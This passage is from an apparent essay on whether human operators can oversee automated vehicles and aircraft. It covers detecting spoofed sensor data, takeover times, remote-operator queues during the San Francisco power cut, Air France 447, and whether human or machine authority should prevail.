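Only 83 of the 1,766 alarms are correct, so one alarm raises the probability of spoofing from 1% to about 4.7%. By Bayes' rule, the new probability is 0.01 × 0.83 / (0.01 × 0.83 + 0.99 × 0.17).

Each further independent check that also finds a mismatch multiplies the odds by 0.83/0.17, or about 4.9:

| Independent checks that all find a mismatch | Probability of spoofing |
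|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 1 | 4.7% |
| 2 | 19% |
| 3 | 54% |
| 4 | 85% |

It is hard to make a second check independent of the first. An operator who looks twice at the same blurred junction will probably make the same mistake twice, and a colleague looking at the same screen may make it too. A second camera angle or a radio call to someone in the yard comes closer to an independent check.

Human checks are more useful when there is already reason for suspicion. In the earlier example of a sensor with a 5% chance of giving a false reading, one machine alert raised the probability to 42%. If an operator then compared the camera with the map and also found a mismatch, it would rise to 78%. If the camera and the map agreed, it would fall to 13%. Either result would help in deciding what to do next.

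Routine checks also produce false alarms. An operator who checked ten vehicles every ten minutes would make 60 checks an hour, and at a 17% error rate about ten of them would be false alarms. The right response also depends on how disruptive it is. A 5% chance that the position is false may be a good reason to slow a vehicle down for a few seconds, but not to send it along a different route.

### Pilots with false instruments

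Airline pilots train for instrument failures far more than most control-room staff do, so they are a useful test of how well people can handle false readings. In *Safety vs. Security* (2019), Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues put 30 pilots qualified on the Airbus A320 in a flight simulator and gave them false information from three safety systems. Two of the systems raised false alarms, and the third guided the aircraft wrongly without any warning.

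The pilots received a false terrain alarm to pull up shortly before landing. Twenty of the 30 broke off their first approach, as their training required. The other ten landed, and seven of them had recognised the alarm as false. Good weather made the error easier to recognise because the pilots could see the ground. Twelve pilots eventually switched the terrain system off.

The collision-avoidance system was harder to deal with because it kept issuing instructions to climb or descend to avoid aircraft that did not exist. Most pilots realised that something was wrong, partly because real instructions of this kind are rare. They still followed four or five on average before reducing the system's sensitivity. Of the 30 pilots, 26 eventually reduced the sensitivity or switched the system off, including 11 who switched it off completely. Across the two alarm systems, pilots switched off the protection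 in 23 of 60 cases, or 38%.

The false landing guidance triggered no alarm. The aircraft followed a descent path that led too far along the runway, and everything looked normal at first. Twenty-six pilots abandoned the first approach, on average about 280 metres above the ground and with little more than a minute left before touchdown. Many became sure that something was wrong only when they could see the lights beside the runway, which show whether an aircraft is too high or too low and do not depend on the radio guidance. The other four pilots could see well enough to correct their path and land.

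Most pilots then found another way to land. Eight of them ignored only the part of the landing system that guides the aircraft's descent and kept using the part that guides it left and right, which still worked. They could do this only because they had identified which part was false.

All the pilots handled the situation without a major incident. They had some advantages over a remote operator, including a window and good weather, and they knew that the experiment concerned cybersecurity. But each flew without the usual second pilot, and most felt that the simulator limited them somewhat.

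Less experienced pilots did worse in *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment*, in which Durieux, Taylor and colleagues (2025) tested 30 student pilots. In the three scenarios, spoofed GPS data led them towards the wrong airport, led them towards the wrong runway in poor visibility, or showed their speed falling to zero after take-off. They took an average of 46.7 seconds to respond, and a yard vehicle at 20 kilometres an hour would travel about 260 metres in that time.

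The most experienced group responded in 42 seconds on average and the beginners in 52, but this finding is tentative because the reported significance test is not suited to comparing 30 people in three groups. Participants at every level of experience often misdiagnosed the problem. All of them seemed to assume at first that a radio or navigation instrument had failed, and some reacted dangerously, for example by diving steeply to regain speed they had never lost.

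### People usually suspect a fault

Operators in other fields also tend to assume an ordinary failure. In *The operator's role in cybersecurity*, Nystad (2023) reports on interviews with four nuclear plant crews in the United States and Sweden. All four would investigate any abnormal reading, and three would first assume a technical failure. Nystad also describes an exercise in which five air traffic controllers saw increasingly strange data. They did not suspect an attack until the last scenario, when the radar picture showed duplicated aircraft and a message from the intruders.

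It is usually reasonable to assume that a false reading comes from a fault rather than an attack, since faults are far more common, and the assumption does little harm if the response is safe in either case. Adams, Murchison and Bruneau (2019), in *Investigating Cyber Threats in a Nuclear Power Plant*, gave a two-person crew simulated coolant leaks while some indicators falsely showed normal conditions, much as Stuxnet had hidden its effects from operators. The crew noticed that some indicators did not respond properly to their actions, but they mostly followed their procedures and left the diagnosis for later. The reactor core had enough cooling in every scenario.

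One crew is very little evidence, and the plant's automatic safety systems also acted, so we can't tell from this result how much the crew contributed. It does suggest that operators need a procedure that works without a correct diagnosis. The student pilots who dived, by contrast, based their response on the false speed.

Warnings and training can make people more suspicious. Kurt, Farag and colleagues (2026), in *Utilising EEG and eye-tracking in maritime GNSS spoofing incidents*, tested 61 qualified seafarers on a simulated passage through the Istanbul Strait, during which the ship's satellite position became false. Compared with those given a routine briefing, seafarers whose briefing covered cyberattacks reported more suspicion, relied less on the main electronic display and cross-checked more. They also performed better overall, and more of them made a safe passage.

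In *Fake Aircraft, Real Threats*, Hagl, Boonsong and colleagues (2026) tested eight experienced air traffic controllers with falsified surveillance data. They gained points for correctly identifying a problem and lost points for mistakes and omissions. Every score was negative both before and after a video lesson, although the average improved by about 49%. Some of that improvement may have come from the controllers' additional practice rather than the lesson.

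Warnings do not always have a measurable effect. Nystad's team warned eight nuclear operators about a possible cyber incident before two of their four simulator runs. The operators' ratings of their workload, confidence and understanding did not differ significantly between runs with and without a warning, but such a small experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. The ship result was more encouraging, but it came soon after a briefing, and an operator in the middle of an uneventful month may be much less alert.

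These experiments are also a reason to be careful with estimates based on expert opinion. *Improvement of ship operator reliability* (2025) used a model based on expert opinion to estimate human reliability during GPS spoofing on a ship's bridge at 97.4%. The Duke participants scored about 83% on a simpler task, when the system had prompted them to check.

### Too much trust, then too little

Automation bias is the tendency to favour what an automated system suggests and to ignore contrary information, even when that information is correct. It can lead operators to miss a problem because the system has not raised an alarm, or to follow a wrong instruction despite other evidence. In one flight-simulator experiment, every pilot who received a false automated instruction to shut down an engine did so, although the same pilots insisted in interviews that they would only have reduced its power.

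Reliable automation can make false readings harder for an operator to catch. A system that is right for months gives its operator little reason to check it and little practice at doing so. INTERTANKO's *Jamming and Spoofing of Global Navigation Satellite Systems (GNSS)* (2025), a guide from a tanker owners' association, warns that reliance on satellite positions has made watch officers complacent and eroded their ability to navigate when those positions are unreliable. Adding a second person does not reliably solve the problem. In experiments with flight crews, a second crew member did not reduce automation bias, which makes sense if both people are looking at the same instruments.

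Durieux and colleagues measured where their student pilots looked. On average, the pilots gave 70.7% of their attention to the main flight display and related GPS data, although other instruments could have revealed the problem. Pilots who looked at the main display more tended to notice the problem later, but the link was weak. The researchers also recorded signs that pilots were looking for evidence to support their first explanation, which were about equally common at every level of experience. One person judged these signs without a validated scale, so the finding needs further research before it can be treated as a measurement of bias.

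False alarms push people toward distrust. In Smith and colleagues' experiment, 29 of the 30 pilots felt at least some distrust of the terrain system after its false alarms, and 29 felt the same about the collision-avoidance system after its alarms. None of the 12 pilots who switched the terrain system off would have trusted it later in the flight. Switching it off was understandable, since they were sure of their position and the alarm was distracting them, but it left them without protection if a real danger arose later.

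An operator who distrusts one source may also begin to doubt others that are still working. When someone told IFE's reactor operator about the possible cyberattack, the operator began to doubt other plant information too. Some of that doubt was sensible, because one attack can affect several readings, but an operator who distrusts everything on the screen is not much better able to act than one who trusts it all.

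A lower alarm threshold can therefore help the software catch more errors but still make the whole system less safe, if operators start ignoring the alarms or switching them off. It helps if operators can reject one source and keep the rest, as the eight pilots did when they ignored only the descent guidance. A muted alarm should also stay visible on the screen, with a prompt to restore it once the sensor passes a new check.

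### A display with its own source

The main design rule is to give any operator expected to catch false readings a display fed by an independent source. *GNSS disruption at sea*, guidance from the shipping insurer UK P&I Club, similarly advises crews to verify their position often and not rely too heavily on a single data source.

Some products already follow this rule. MarineLink reports that PntGuard, a system for ships, receives a separate positioning signal from Iridium's low-orbit satellites and displays the falsified and true positions together. The companies behind it say the signal is around 1,000 times stronger than GPS and resists jamming and spoofing. Their claim does not cover how quickly crews notice and respond when the two positions differ.

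The independent source should appear next to the reading it checks. In one of Durieux and colleagues' scenarios, a second screen showed a correct map because the simulator could not falsify it. Pilots could see that they were leaving their route if they compared the two screens, but could miss it if they concentrated on the main display. For a yard vehicle, the screen could show the satellite position beside a position from the laser scanner, with the distance between them in metres, so that the operator would not have to remember to look for a discrepancy.

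A display that seems independent may also rely on the false data it is supposed to check. For example, the control-room software might select the yard camera nearest to the vehicle's reported position. If that position is false, the operator may see an empty lane and conclude that the camera has failed, or see a similar vehicle and conclude that all is well. A camera mounted on the vehicle avoids this problem, unless the software uses the same false position to draw lane markings over the picture. The picture also needs a live clock, because the operator could otherwise mistake a frozen image of a clear lane for a live one.

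Researchers still have little direct evidence on which displays work best for driverless ground vehicles. ARC's *Enhancing Fault Tolerance and Resilience in Autonomous Ground Vehicles* describes a project, begun in 2025, to design operator displays for vehicles whose sensors have been attacked and to test the displays with people in simulation. The project aims to help operators respond quickly and accurately without overloading them.

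Until such results are available, a sensible starting point from the Duke work is to ask the operator for checks at places that are easy to tell apart, before an error could become dangerous. In the yard, the operator might check at a numbered junction just before a vehicle enters an area where people walk. If the number in the camera picture does not match the map, the operator can stop the vehicle there without first working out whether the cause is a loose cable, a reflection or an attack.

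## Does a human have time to take over?

A person has time to take over if the whole intervention fits into the time before the error does harm. For someone supervising a vehicle from elsewhere, that means:

*T*(alarm) + *T*(wait) + *T*(response) + *T*(link) + *T*(machine) < *T*(harm)

The time a human needs to take over includes the delay between the data going wrong and the alarm sounding, the wait for a free operator, the operator's response time, the transmission delay in both directions, and the time the machine needs to carry out the command. Someone sitting at the machine's own controls avoids the wait for an operator and the transmission delay. Most of the research concerns people in this position, mainly drivers of partly automated cars.

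### From alarm to action

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, divide a driver's response into noticing the warning, understanding it, choosing what to do, getting hands and feet to the controls, and steering or braking. Most studies report only the total. Comparisons between test conditions still give a rough idea of what slows each stage:

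| Stage | Measured times |
|---|---|
| Alarm | In Tadj's simulated plant, half an hour (median) for replayed readings and about five hours for a slow drift |
| Attention | A purely visual warning added 1.4 seconds compared with sound or vibration |
| Understanding and decision | Surrounding traffic added 0.5 seconds |
| Action | Holding a device such as a phone added 1.3 seconds |
| Transmission | 0.1 to 0.3 seconds each way on average, 0.5 seconds at worst |

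The three middle rows come from Zhang and colleagues, and the figures for attention and traffic are each based on five or fewer studies. The transmission times come from *Remote Back Seat Operators*, in which Senator Edward J. Markey's office collected answers from American driverless-vehicle companies. Some of the companies gave no figure.

Transmission is usually the smallest of these delays. At 30 metres a second (108 kilometres an hour), a vehicle travels 9 metres during a round trip of 0.3 seconds. The delay matters more when a person steers remotely, because they are then always reacting to an old picture. The senator's report cites research suggesting that a delay of 0.3 seconds can make remote driving dangerous.

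### How quickly drivers respond

Zhang and colleagues combined the results of 129 experiments, which had 4,556 participants in total. On average, drivers intervened 2.72 seconds after a warning or after a hazard became visible. At 30 metres a second, a car travels about 81 metres in 2.7 seconds. If it then brakes at 6 metres per second squared, it needs another 75 metres to stop.

Average takeover times for individual test conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The slowest group had a 60-second countdown and no reason to rush. Drivers averaged 2.25 seconds in highly urgent situations and 3.95 seconds in situations with little urgency, so these times partly reflect how urgent drivers thought the situation was.

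Nearly all of those experiments used simulators. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) review 100 papers and calculate an average takeover time of only 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers recorded in real cars. Drivers in manufacturers' trials are usually trained and watching the road, so that figure is probably too low for the general public and certainly too low for an operator who is looking at a different vehicle when the alarm sounds.

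An average also shows little about the slowest people. *Transition from automated to manual driving* (Martens and Zhang, 2020) makes this point about the 129 experiments and adds that collisions are outliers. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues cite, older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84. If their times followed a lognormal curve, a common shape for data with a long tail of slow times, one driver in 20 would need more than 7.8 seconds. About 8% would miss a 7-second limit, which is common in research. The test was not urgent, and some drivers would have hurried if it had been.

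All these takeover times are measured from a warning or a visible hazard, and a false sensor reading may produce neither. *Simulating automated vehicle take-overs*, an earlier review, lists silent failures among the factors that significantly affect takeover time. The student pilots who received spoofed GPS data took 46.7 seconds to respond. Although flying and driving differ, that is a better guide to response times with corrupted data than the 2.7 seconds for driving.

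### Touching the controls and controlling well

Drivers take about the same time to put their hands back on the wheel in any situation, possibly because the movement is close to a reflex. Liang and colleagues therefore measure the time to the driver's first conscious input, which researchers usually define as turning the wheel by more than two degrees or pressing the brake pedal by more than 10%. After that input, the driver still has to steady the car and carry out a manoeuvre.

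Drivers who respond quickly can still control the vehicle poorly. In one experiment in the review, drivers with a time budget of 3 seconds responded in about 2.1 seconds, while those with 15 seconds took 3.1, but the researchers still recommended 15 seconds. Across the review, recommended budgets range from 5 to 15 seconds. Liang and colleagues found that these budgets exceeded takeover times by an average of 6 seconds. Adding the average takeover time of 2.65 seconds gives 8.65 seconds, in which a vehicle moving at 30 metres a second travels about 260 metres, three times the distance calculated from the baseline figure.

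Drivers may take a very early warning for a false alarm and ignore it, so a longer time budget is not always better. Liang and colleagues propose predicting each driver's takeover time and adding a buffer, although they say the idea needs more testing.

An operator who only has to press a stop button needs much less of that buffer, because they don't have to steer. Suppose the yard vehicle is travelling at 20 kilometres an hour, 30 metres from an area where people walk. If the alarm sounds at once, a free operator responds in 2.7 seconds and the link adds 0.3, the vehicle travels about 17 metres before it starts to brake. Braking at 2 metres per second squared takes nearly 8 metres more, so it stops with between 5 and 6 metres to spare. One more second spent working out which screen is correct would use up that margin.

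### The ironies of automation

The cognitive psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying difficulty in "Ironies of Automation", a widely cited 1983 paper. Designers automate the work they know how to automate and leave the rest to a person. The operator is then responsible for the hardest situations but no longer practises the necessary skills in daily work. The operator also has to monitor a process that hardly ever goes wrong, which is tiring. Bainbridge concluded that operators of automated systems need more training than they did before automation.

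A person who has not been controlling a process is slower to notice trouble and understands the situation less well when they have to act. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem.

The driving studies give both ideas some support. Within an experiment, people took control a full second faster the second time than the first, so practice helps, but a real emergency is often a person's first takeover. Drivers whose automation required them to keep monitoring the road took an average of 2.14 seconds to take over, while those whose automation let them do other things took 2.80. The two groups came from different experiments, but Zhang and colleagues still found that the monitoring drivers were faster after adjusting statistically for other differences.

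A remote assistant may be further out of the loop than any of these drivers. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that the robotaxi company's agents do not continuously monitor any vehicle. They answer specific requests, so an agent starts each request without having followed the scene.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 was flying at night from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The captain had left the cockpit, and two copilots were at the controls. According to the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by BEA, the French accident investigation bureau, ice crystals probably blocked the pitot probes, the tubes used to measure airspeed. The measured airspeeds became inconsistent and the autopilot disconnected. The flight controls also switched to alternate law, a mode that no longer protected the aircraft from stalling.

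The pilots then made "inappropriate control inputs that destabilized the flight path", according to the bureau, as quoted in AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012). The aircraft stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* notes that the pilots never referred to it. The aircraft hit the sea a little over four minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and all 228 people on board died.

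The disconnection was defensible because the measured airspeeds disagreed. But it gave control to the crew without warning, when they had the least reliable information and the fewest automatic protections. The crew had four minutes, far longer than the 2.7 seconds in the driving studies, but in that time they did not work out what the aircraft was doing.

The copilots had advantages that a remote operator lacks. They could feel the aircraft move, had only one aircraft to monitor, and controlled it without a radio link. If trained people in that position can misread a sudden handover, a remote operator can too. But a yard vehicle can brake to a halt in a few seconds, while an aircraft can't stop in mid-air to give its crew time to think. The comparison with copilots is therefore closest for machines that can't stop safely at any moment, such as large drones.

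We also can't estimate from the accident how often handovers fail. Investigators studied it because it ended in disaster, and other aircraft had lost airspeed data due to ice and landed safely.

### Hundreds of requests at once

When one person looks after dozens of vehicles, the time that person needs to take over is only part of the problem. A manager deciding how many operators to employ might begin with the average load, *A* = *λ*/*μ*, where *λ* is the number of requests per hour and *μ* is the number one operator can handle per hour.

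An imaginary fleet of 600 driverless vehicles has 30 operators on duty. Each vehicle needs help once every two hours, and each request takes two minutes. The fleet therefore makes *λ* = 300 requests an hour, and each operator can handle *μ* = 30 an hour, so *A* = *λ*/*μ* = 10. On average, 10 operators are busy and 20 are free, and a vehicle almost never has to wait.

Now suppose interference makes 400 of the vehicles lose their position at once, and all of them request help. The operators work through the requests 30 at a time. The first 30 vehicles get help immediately, the last ten wait 26 minutes, and the average wait is a little over 12 minutes, even if the rest of the fleet needs nothing in the meantime.

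Lasting interference is worse because the queue does not clear until the interference ends. If each of the 400 vehicles needs a new confirmation after every ten minutes of driving, the 30 operators, who complete 15 requests a minute, need almost 27 minutes to get round them all. In each round, a vehicle drives for ten minutes, gets help for two and stands waiting for nearly 15. With 60 operators, the repeated wait would fall to about 80 seconds, although the last vehicles in the first rush would still wait 12 minutes.

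Average load is a poor guide to how many remote operators are needed, because a common-cause failure makes requests for help arrive together rather than independently. *Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2019) models a remote support centre whose requests come in batches, and weighs the number of agents against the reliability of the service and the safety of the vehicles.

*Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) estimates how long driverless vehicles across the United States could wait for a remote operator. If vehicles needed five minutes of help once every 397 hours, 19,072 operators could support them. If an event made vehicles need remote drivers at the same time, there could be 147,000 requests, or nearly eight per operator, and the last vehicles would wait about 35 minutes. The 397-hour figure comes from Waymo's 2018 testing and is out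 of date, but a lower rate of everyday requests might make the shortage during such an event worse, because a company would then employ fewer operators.

Operators may be able to handle more than one request at a time. *Introducing ROADS* (2025), which compared ways to guide automated vehicles past road works, found that participants could handle several requests in parallel, within limits, and were more satisfied with two than with one. But the participants were alert and rested, and an operator in the second hour of an emergency may not be.

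### The San Francisco power cut

A real fleet faced a rush of this kind on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. The event is useful evidence about operator capacity, although corrupted sensors did not cause the rush. The traffic lights really were dark, and the cars could generally tell.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a remote agent before crossing. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day. But many requests came at once, and the backlog delayed some responses.

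According to Waymo's (2026) filing with the California regulator, some signals were dark from noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm the number of requests rose far above normal, and at about 5:55 pm the company suspended its service. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 cars operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. In over 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. The count includes stops in ordinary congestion as well as those at dark signals.

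The remaining stops did a disproportionate amount of damage. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars obstructed emergency services, and one ambulance lost 40 minutes. City staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and The Voice of San Francisco reports that one caller was on hold for 53 minutes. The hotline was the city's way to reach someone with power over the cars, and it became overloaded in the same emergency that overloaded remote assistance.

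Philip Koopman, who researches the safety of driverless cars, described the stalls in Fortune (2025) as a failure of operational management, not software. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith speculates that poor sorting of requests could have compounded the delays. Some robotaxis were blocking others, so an agent who answered requests in order of arrival might clear a car that still had nowhere to go.

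Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic signals, and a way to mark a whole region as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. Marking a region replaces hundreds of separate answers with one decision, which may shorten the queue more than hiring would, but a mistaken decision affects every car in the region.

The power cut is hard to compare more closely with the queue example because Waymo representatives declined to tell the city how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic. I expect each request to take longer when sensors are corrupted, because an agent whose vehicle has the wrong position must first find out what is wrong, while an agent looking at a dark traffic light sees an accurate picture and has a simple question to answer. A vehicle that has to wait also needs a safe place to do so, which the fallback must provide.

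### Nominal and effective authority

Authority is only nominal, not effective, if the person who holds it can't change what happens. Waymo's agents were allowed to clear cars through a dark junction all evening, but a car at the back of the queue had to wait until an agent was free. In February 2026 the company had about 70 agents on duty for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43.

*SoK*, a study of AI in critical infrastructure by Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), treats the loss of effective control as a security risk in its own right. The causes it lists include automation bias, unsafe handoffs and decisions at machine speed. Operators can lose effective control in these ways while keeping the formal right to intervene, so an audit that checks only permissions would miss these causes.

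Drills can give a rough measure of the gap between the authority operators have on paper and the authority they can use. Suppose operators notice a simulated false position in 80% of unannounced drills, choose the right response in 80% of those, and then get the command to the vehicle in time in 75% of the drills where they chose correctly. They have effective authority in 48% of cases (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.75), although the procedure gives them authority in every case. Breaking the figure down also shows where to spend money. For example, a faster network would not help in the 20% of cases where operators don't notice the false position.

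A remote assistant whose job is only to advise can still determine what a driverless car does. Driverless-car companies told Senator Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice from remote assistants. But American accident investigators found that a Waymo car passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from an assistant.

### Who takes the blame

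After an accident, people tend to blame whoever had nominal authority. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls that person a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the nearest human absorbs the blame for a system they had little control over, which protects the system and the companies behind it.

Air France 447 is one of Elish's cases. The copilots contributed to the crash through their inputs, but they had no control over earlier decisions about the probes. AVweb reports that Airbus and Air France already knew of deficiencies in the probes and had begun modifying aircraft two days before the accident, and that the European regulator had decided not to make the change mandatory. The official findings include the probes, so the crew did not take all the blame, but an account that started when the autopilot disconnected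 would have left out much of the cause.

A reasonable reply to Elish is that people have little reason to prepare if nobody in particular is responsible. An owner who has to name a responsible person must consider whether that person can do the job, and has a motive to pay for training and enough staff. The person named also has grounds to refuse a shift with too many vehicles.

I think the reply holds for owners and managers but is much weaker for the operator on shift, who can't hire 30 more people or redesign the alarm. If the operator is held responsible for a crash, the company can save money on staffing without taking the blame.

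San Francisco offers modest evidence. City supervisors questioned Waymo, not individual agents, and its representatives accepted responsibility for the communication failures. They also described more training for hotline dispatchers and a new system for prioritizing problems. Waymo had announced some changes before the hearing, within days of the power cut, and at the hearing it would not say when it would increase operational capacity. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown fed holiday traffic* (2026) reports that the mayor later asked the state for stricter standards, following gridlock involving Waymo cars on 4 July. The gridlock may have had causes other than a shortage of operators.

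## Should the human or the machine prevail when they disagree?

Even when a person has the time and information to step in, the machine may act against their wishes. A worker may press stop while the yard vehicle's software keeps driving, or an operator may order the vehicle forward while its software keeps the brakes on. Designers have to decide in advance which should prevail. Some argue that the human always should, others that the machine should be able to block a dangerous command, and others that authority should shift between the two as the situation changes. Most of these arguments come from work on aircraft and cars, where the person is on board.

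### The human has the last word

Billings (1991), in *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, made the classic case for human command while drawing up guidelines for airliner cockpits at NASA. The law holds the pilot responsible for the flight's safety, and the pilot cannot meet that responsibility without the authority to act on it. Automation also fails, and digital computers fail in unpredicted ways. The pilot then has to notice the failure, correct its effects and continue the flight, so the automation must not be able to prevent this.

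Billings also objected to fixed limits. If software stops a pilot from banking past a certain angle, it is enforcing a decision that a human designer made years earlier without seeing the situation. Billings mentions a wide-body airliner whose pilot had to bank abruptly to 50 degrees to avoid a collision, and several crews who exceeded their aircraft's load limits and nearly always brought the damaged aircraft back. Breaking a limit can evidently save an aircraft, but these cases don't show how often a limit would have saved a pilot who was making a mistake.

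Billings holds that a person in command must be involved in the operation, and that to be involved they must be informed. They must also be able to monitor the automation, which must behave predictably. By these principles, the yard operator with the false map is only nominally in command.

In 1991, Billings thought that computers could respond to new situations only in narrow, well-understood fields. That premise is weaker now that driverless taxis handle many situations that nobody scripted. The argument from unpredictable failure does not depend on it, however, and applies directly to false sensor readings.

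### The machine may block a dangerous command

Flight envelope protection is software that keeps an aircraft within the speeds, angles and loads it can safely withstand. In an Airbus A320's normal mode, it prevents the pilot from raising the nose more than 30 degrees or lowering it more than 15. Defenders of such protection argue, according to Aviation Today (1999), that pilots who have it do not have to think about overstressing the aircraft or losing control of it. A pilot who suddenly sees another aircraft ahead can pull as hard as possible and rely on the software to keep the aircraft within its limits.

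The same reasoning applies to automatic emergency braking in cars. A driver who hasn't seen an obstacle can't use the authority to brake for it, and by the time the driver responds to a warning, it may be too late.

In *Driver Override for Safety-Critical Vehicles and Networks*, Atkins (2009) describes a limited form of machine override. The human remains the ultimate authority until the risk becomes "grave". The software continually monitors the vehicle, predicts near-term risk, works out how to reduce it and warns the operator if there is time. It overrides the operator only to restore a safe state, and only at the last moment when a safe recovery is still possible. Such software could stop an operator from driving into a wall but could not choose the destination.

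The software has to predict "grave risk" from sensor data that may be corrupted. If its estimate of the yard vehicle's position is wrong by 30 metres, it may predict a collision with a stack of containers that is nowhere near, or a clear path along a lane full of people. It also uses that estimate to calculate the way back to a safe state.

Inagaki (2011), in *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent 'Erroneous' Behaviour*, explains that Japanese car makers at the time designed automatic braking to soften collisions rather than prevent them, because regulators feared that drivers would otherwise stop watching the road. Inagaki doubted that this would happen with a system that acts only in emergencies, because a driver who relied on it would gain a few seconds at the risk of their life, whereas relying on cruise control gives a driver time to relax or find the way.

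### Authority moves with the situation

Human attention, available time and the quality of the machine's data all change from minute to minute, so any fixed rule will sometimes give authority to the party less able to use it. *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems* (Inagaki and Sheridan, 2012) starts from this problem. It accepts that people should usually be in charge, but argues that the machine must sometimes take authority on its own initiative and give it back afterwards.

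A driver can make two kinds of error. He or she may fail to do something necessary, such as braking when the car in front slows sharply, or may do something dangerous, such as moving into a lane where a faster car is coming up from behind. In either case the machine can warn the driver or act itself. In Inagaki's scheme, the system first helps the driver to see the situation, then warns, and acts only if the driver does not respond or has no time left.

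A flexible rule needs a way to determine when authority should shift between human and machine. If software does this, it also depends on sensors, so Inagaki and Sheridan built a model in which the computer makes mistakes.

### Warning or acting

In the braking case, the computer first checks the traffic. If it finds danger, it checks whether the driver is already braking, and it steps in only if the driver is not. The symbols are:

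- U and S mean that the situation really is unsafe or safe.
- A and NA mean that the driver really is acting or not acting.
- Quotation marks show what the computer has concluded. P("U"|U) is the probability that it recognises an unsafe situation as unsafe, and P("NA"|NA) is the probability that it recognises an inactive driver as inactive.
- IA means that the driver initiates the action, so P(IA|warning) is the probability that a warned driver brakes in time.

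If the situation is unsafe and the driver is doing nothing, the probabilities of preventing an accident are:

Warning: P("U"|U) × P("NA"|NA) × P(IA|warning)

Automatic action: P("U"|U) × P("NA"|NA)

The formulas assume that the two checks fail independently and the warning or the brakes work whenever the computer triggers them. The formula for automatic action omits the last factor, which can't exceed 1, so automatic action is never worse than a warning at preventing accidents. If the three probabilities are 0.95, 0.99 and 0.7, automatic action prevents 94% of accidents and a warning prevents 66%.

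The computer can also intervene when it should not. If it fails to detect that the driver is already braking, the car brakes a little harder than the driver expected, which does little harm. The serious mistake is to classify a safe road as dangerous while the driver is rightly doing nothing. The probability of this mistake is P("U"|S) × P("NA"|NA) whether the computer warns or acts, but a false warning annoys the driver and erodes trust, while false emergency braking may cause the car behind to run into this one.

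Another advantage of automatic braking is that it can start later than a warning, because no person has to react. The computer can use the extra time to collect more data and reduce false detections. Waiting helps less when a sensor is corrupted, because a satellite receiver that is 30 metres out will keep giving the same wrong position.

### What corrupted data changes

Inagaki and Sheridan treat the computer's error rates as fixed, but corrupted sensor data changes those rates, often without anyone noticing. The following figures extend their model with illustrative values, not measurements.

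Suppose a healthy system wrongly reports danger in one safe situation in a thousand, so P("U"|S) is 0.001. It then intervenes wrongly in about 0.1% of the safe cases in which the human is rightly doing nothing. If a fault or an attack raises P("U"|S) to 0.5, the same software, with the same authority, intervenes wrongly in about 50% of those cases.

Whether the machine should still act depends on what its mistakes cost. Let *p* be the share of cases with an inactive driver in which the situation is unsafe, *L* the cost of an accident, and *c* the extra cost of a wrongful action compared with a wrongful warning. Acting is better than warning if:

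*p* × P("U"|U) × (1 − P(IA|warning)) × *L* > (1 − *p*) × P("U"|S) × *c*

Automatic action helps drivers who would not have responded to a warning, but it does harm when it responds to false alarms. If one case in a thousand is unsafe, automatic action by the healthy system is worthwhile as long as an accident is at least 3.5 times as harmful as a wrongful intervention. For the corrupted system, an accident has to be about 1,750 times as harmful.

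That is a high bar for emergency braking with another vehicle close behind, but it may not be for a yard vehicle that slows to walking pace for a few seconds in an empty lane. Corrupted data is therefore a stronger reason to restrict the machine to milder actions than to take away its authority. The calculation also overstates the warning's benefit, because it keeps P(IA|warning) at 0.7. People who receive false alarms on half of all safe occasions will soon stop responding, as the airline pilots did who switched off their terrain warnings.

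Corruption can also hide danger. If mud on a camera cuts P("U"|U) from 0.95 to 0.10, automatic action prevents about 10% of accidents and a warning prevents about 7%. The choice between them then hardly matters, because the machine rarely acts or warns.

A single failure could corrupt both the obstacle sensor and the brake-pedal signal. Multiplying their separate error probabilities would then understate the chance that both are wrong.

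### Hard and soft protection

The lane-change case is different because the machine has to stop the driver from doing something. Inagaki and Sheridan consider two ways to do this. Under hard protection, the car ignores the driver's steering for a while and the driver can't override it. Under soft protection, the wheel becomes stiffer, but the driver can still change lanes by pushing harder.

The computer first detects that the driver is about to change lanes and then checks whether the lane is free. Hard protection prevents a collision with probability P("A"|A) × P("U"|U). Soft protection multiplies this by P(BO|soft protection), the probability that the driver breaks off the manoeuvre on feeling the resistance. Hard protection therefore prevents at least as many accidents. But if the computer wrongly judges a free lane to be occupied, hard protection blocks a safe manoeuvre, while soft protection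 only makes it take more effort.

Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai compared warnings and automatic actions in a driving simulator. Automatic action prevented accidents better when drivers disregarded warnings. Drivers accepted automatic braking well, but they did not fully accept hard protection that blocked lane changes. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people will let a machine do what they have failed to do, but resist a machine that forbids what they want to do. The computer made no errors in those experiments, and drivers still resisted it, so their reluctance is evidence of what people will tolerate, not of which design is safer.

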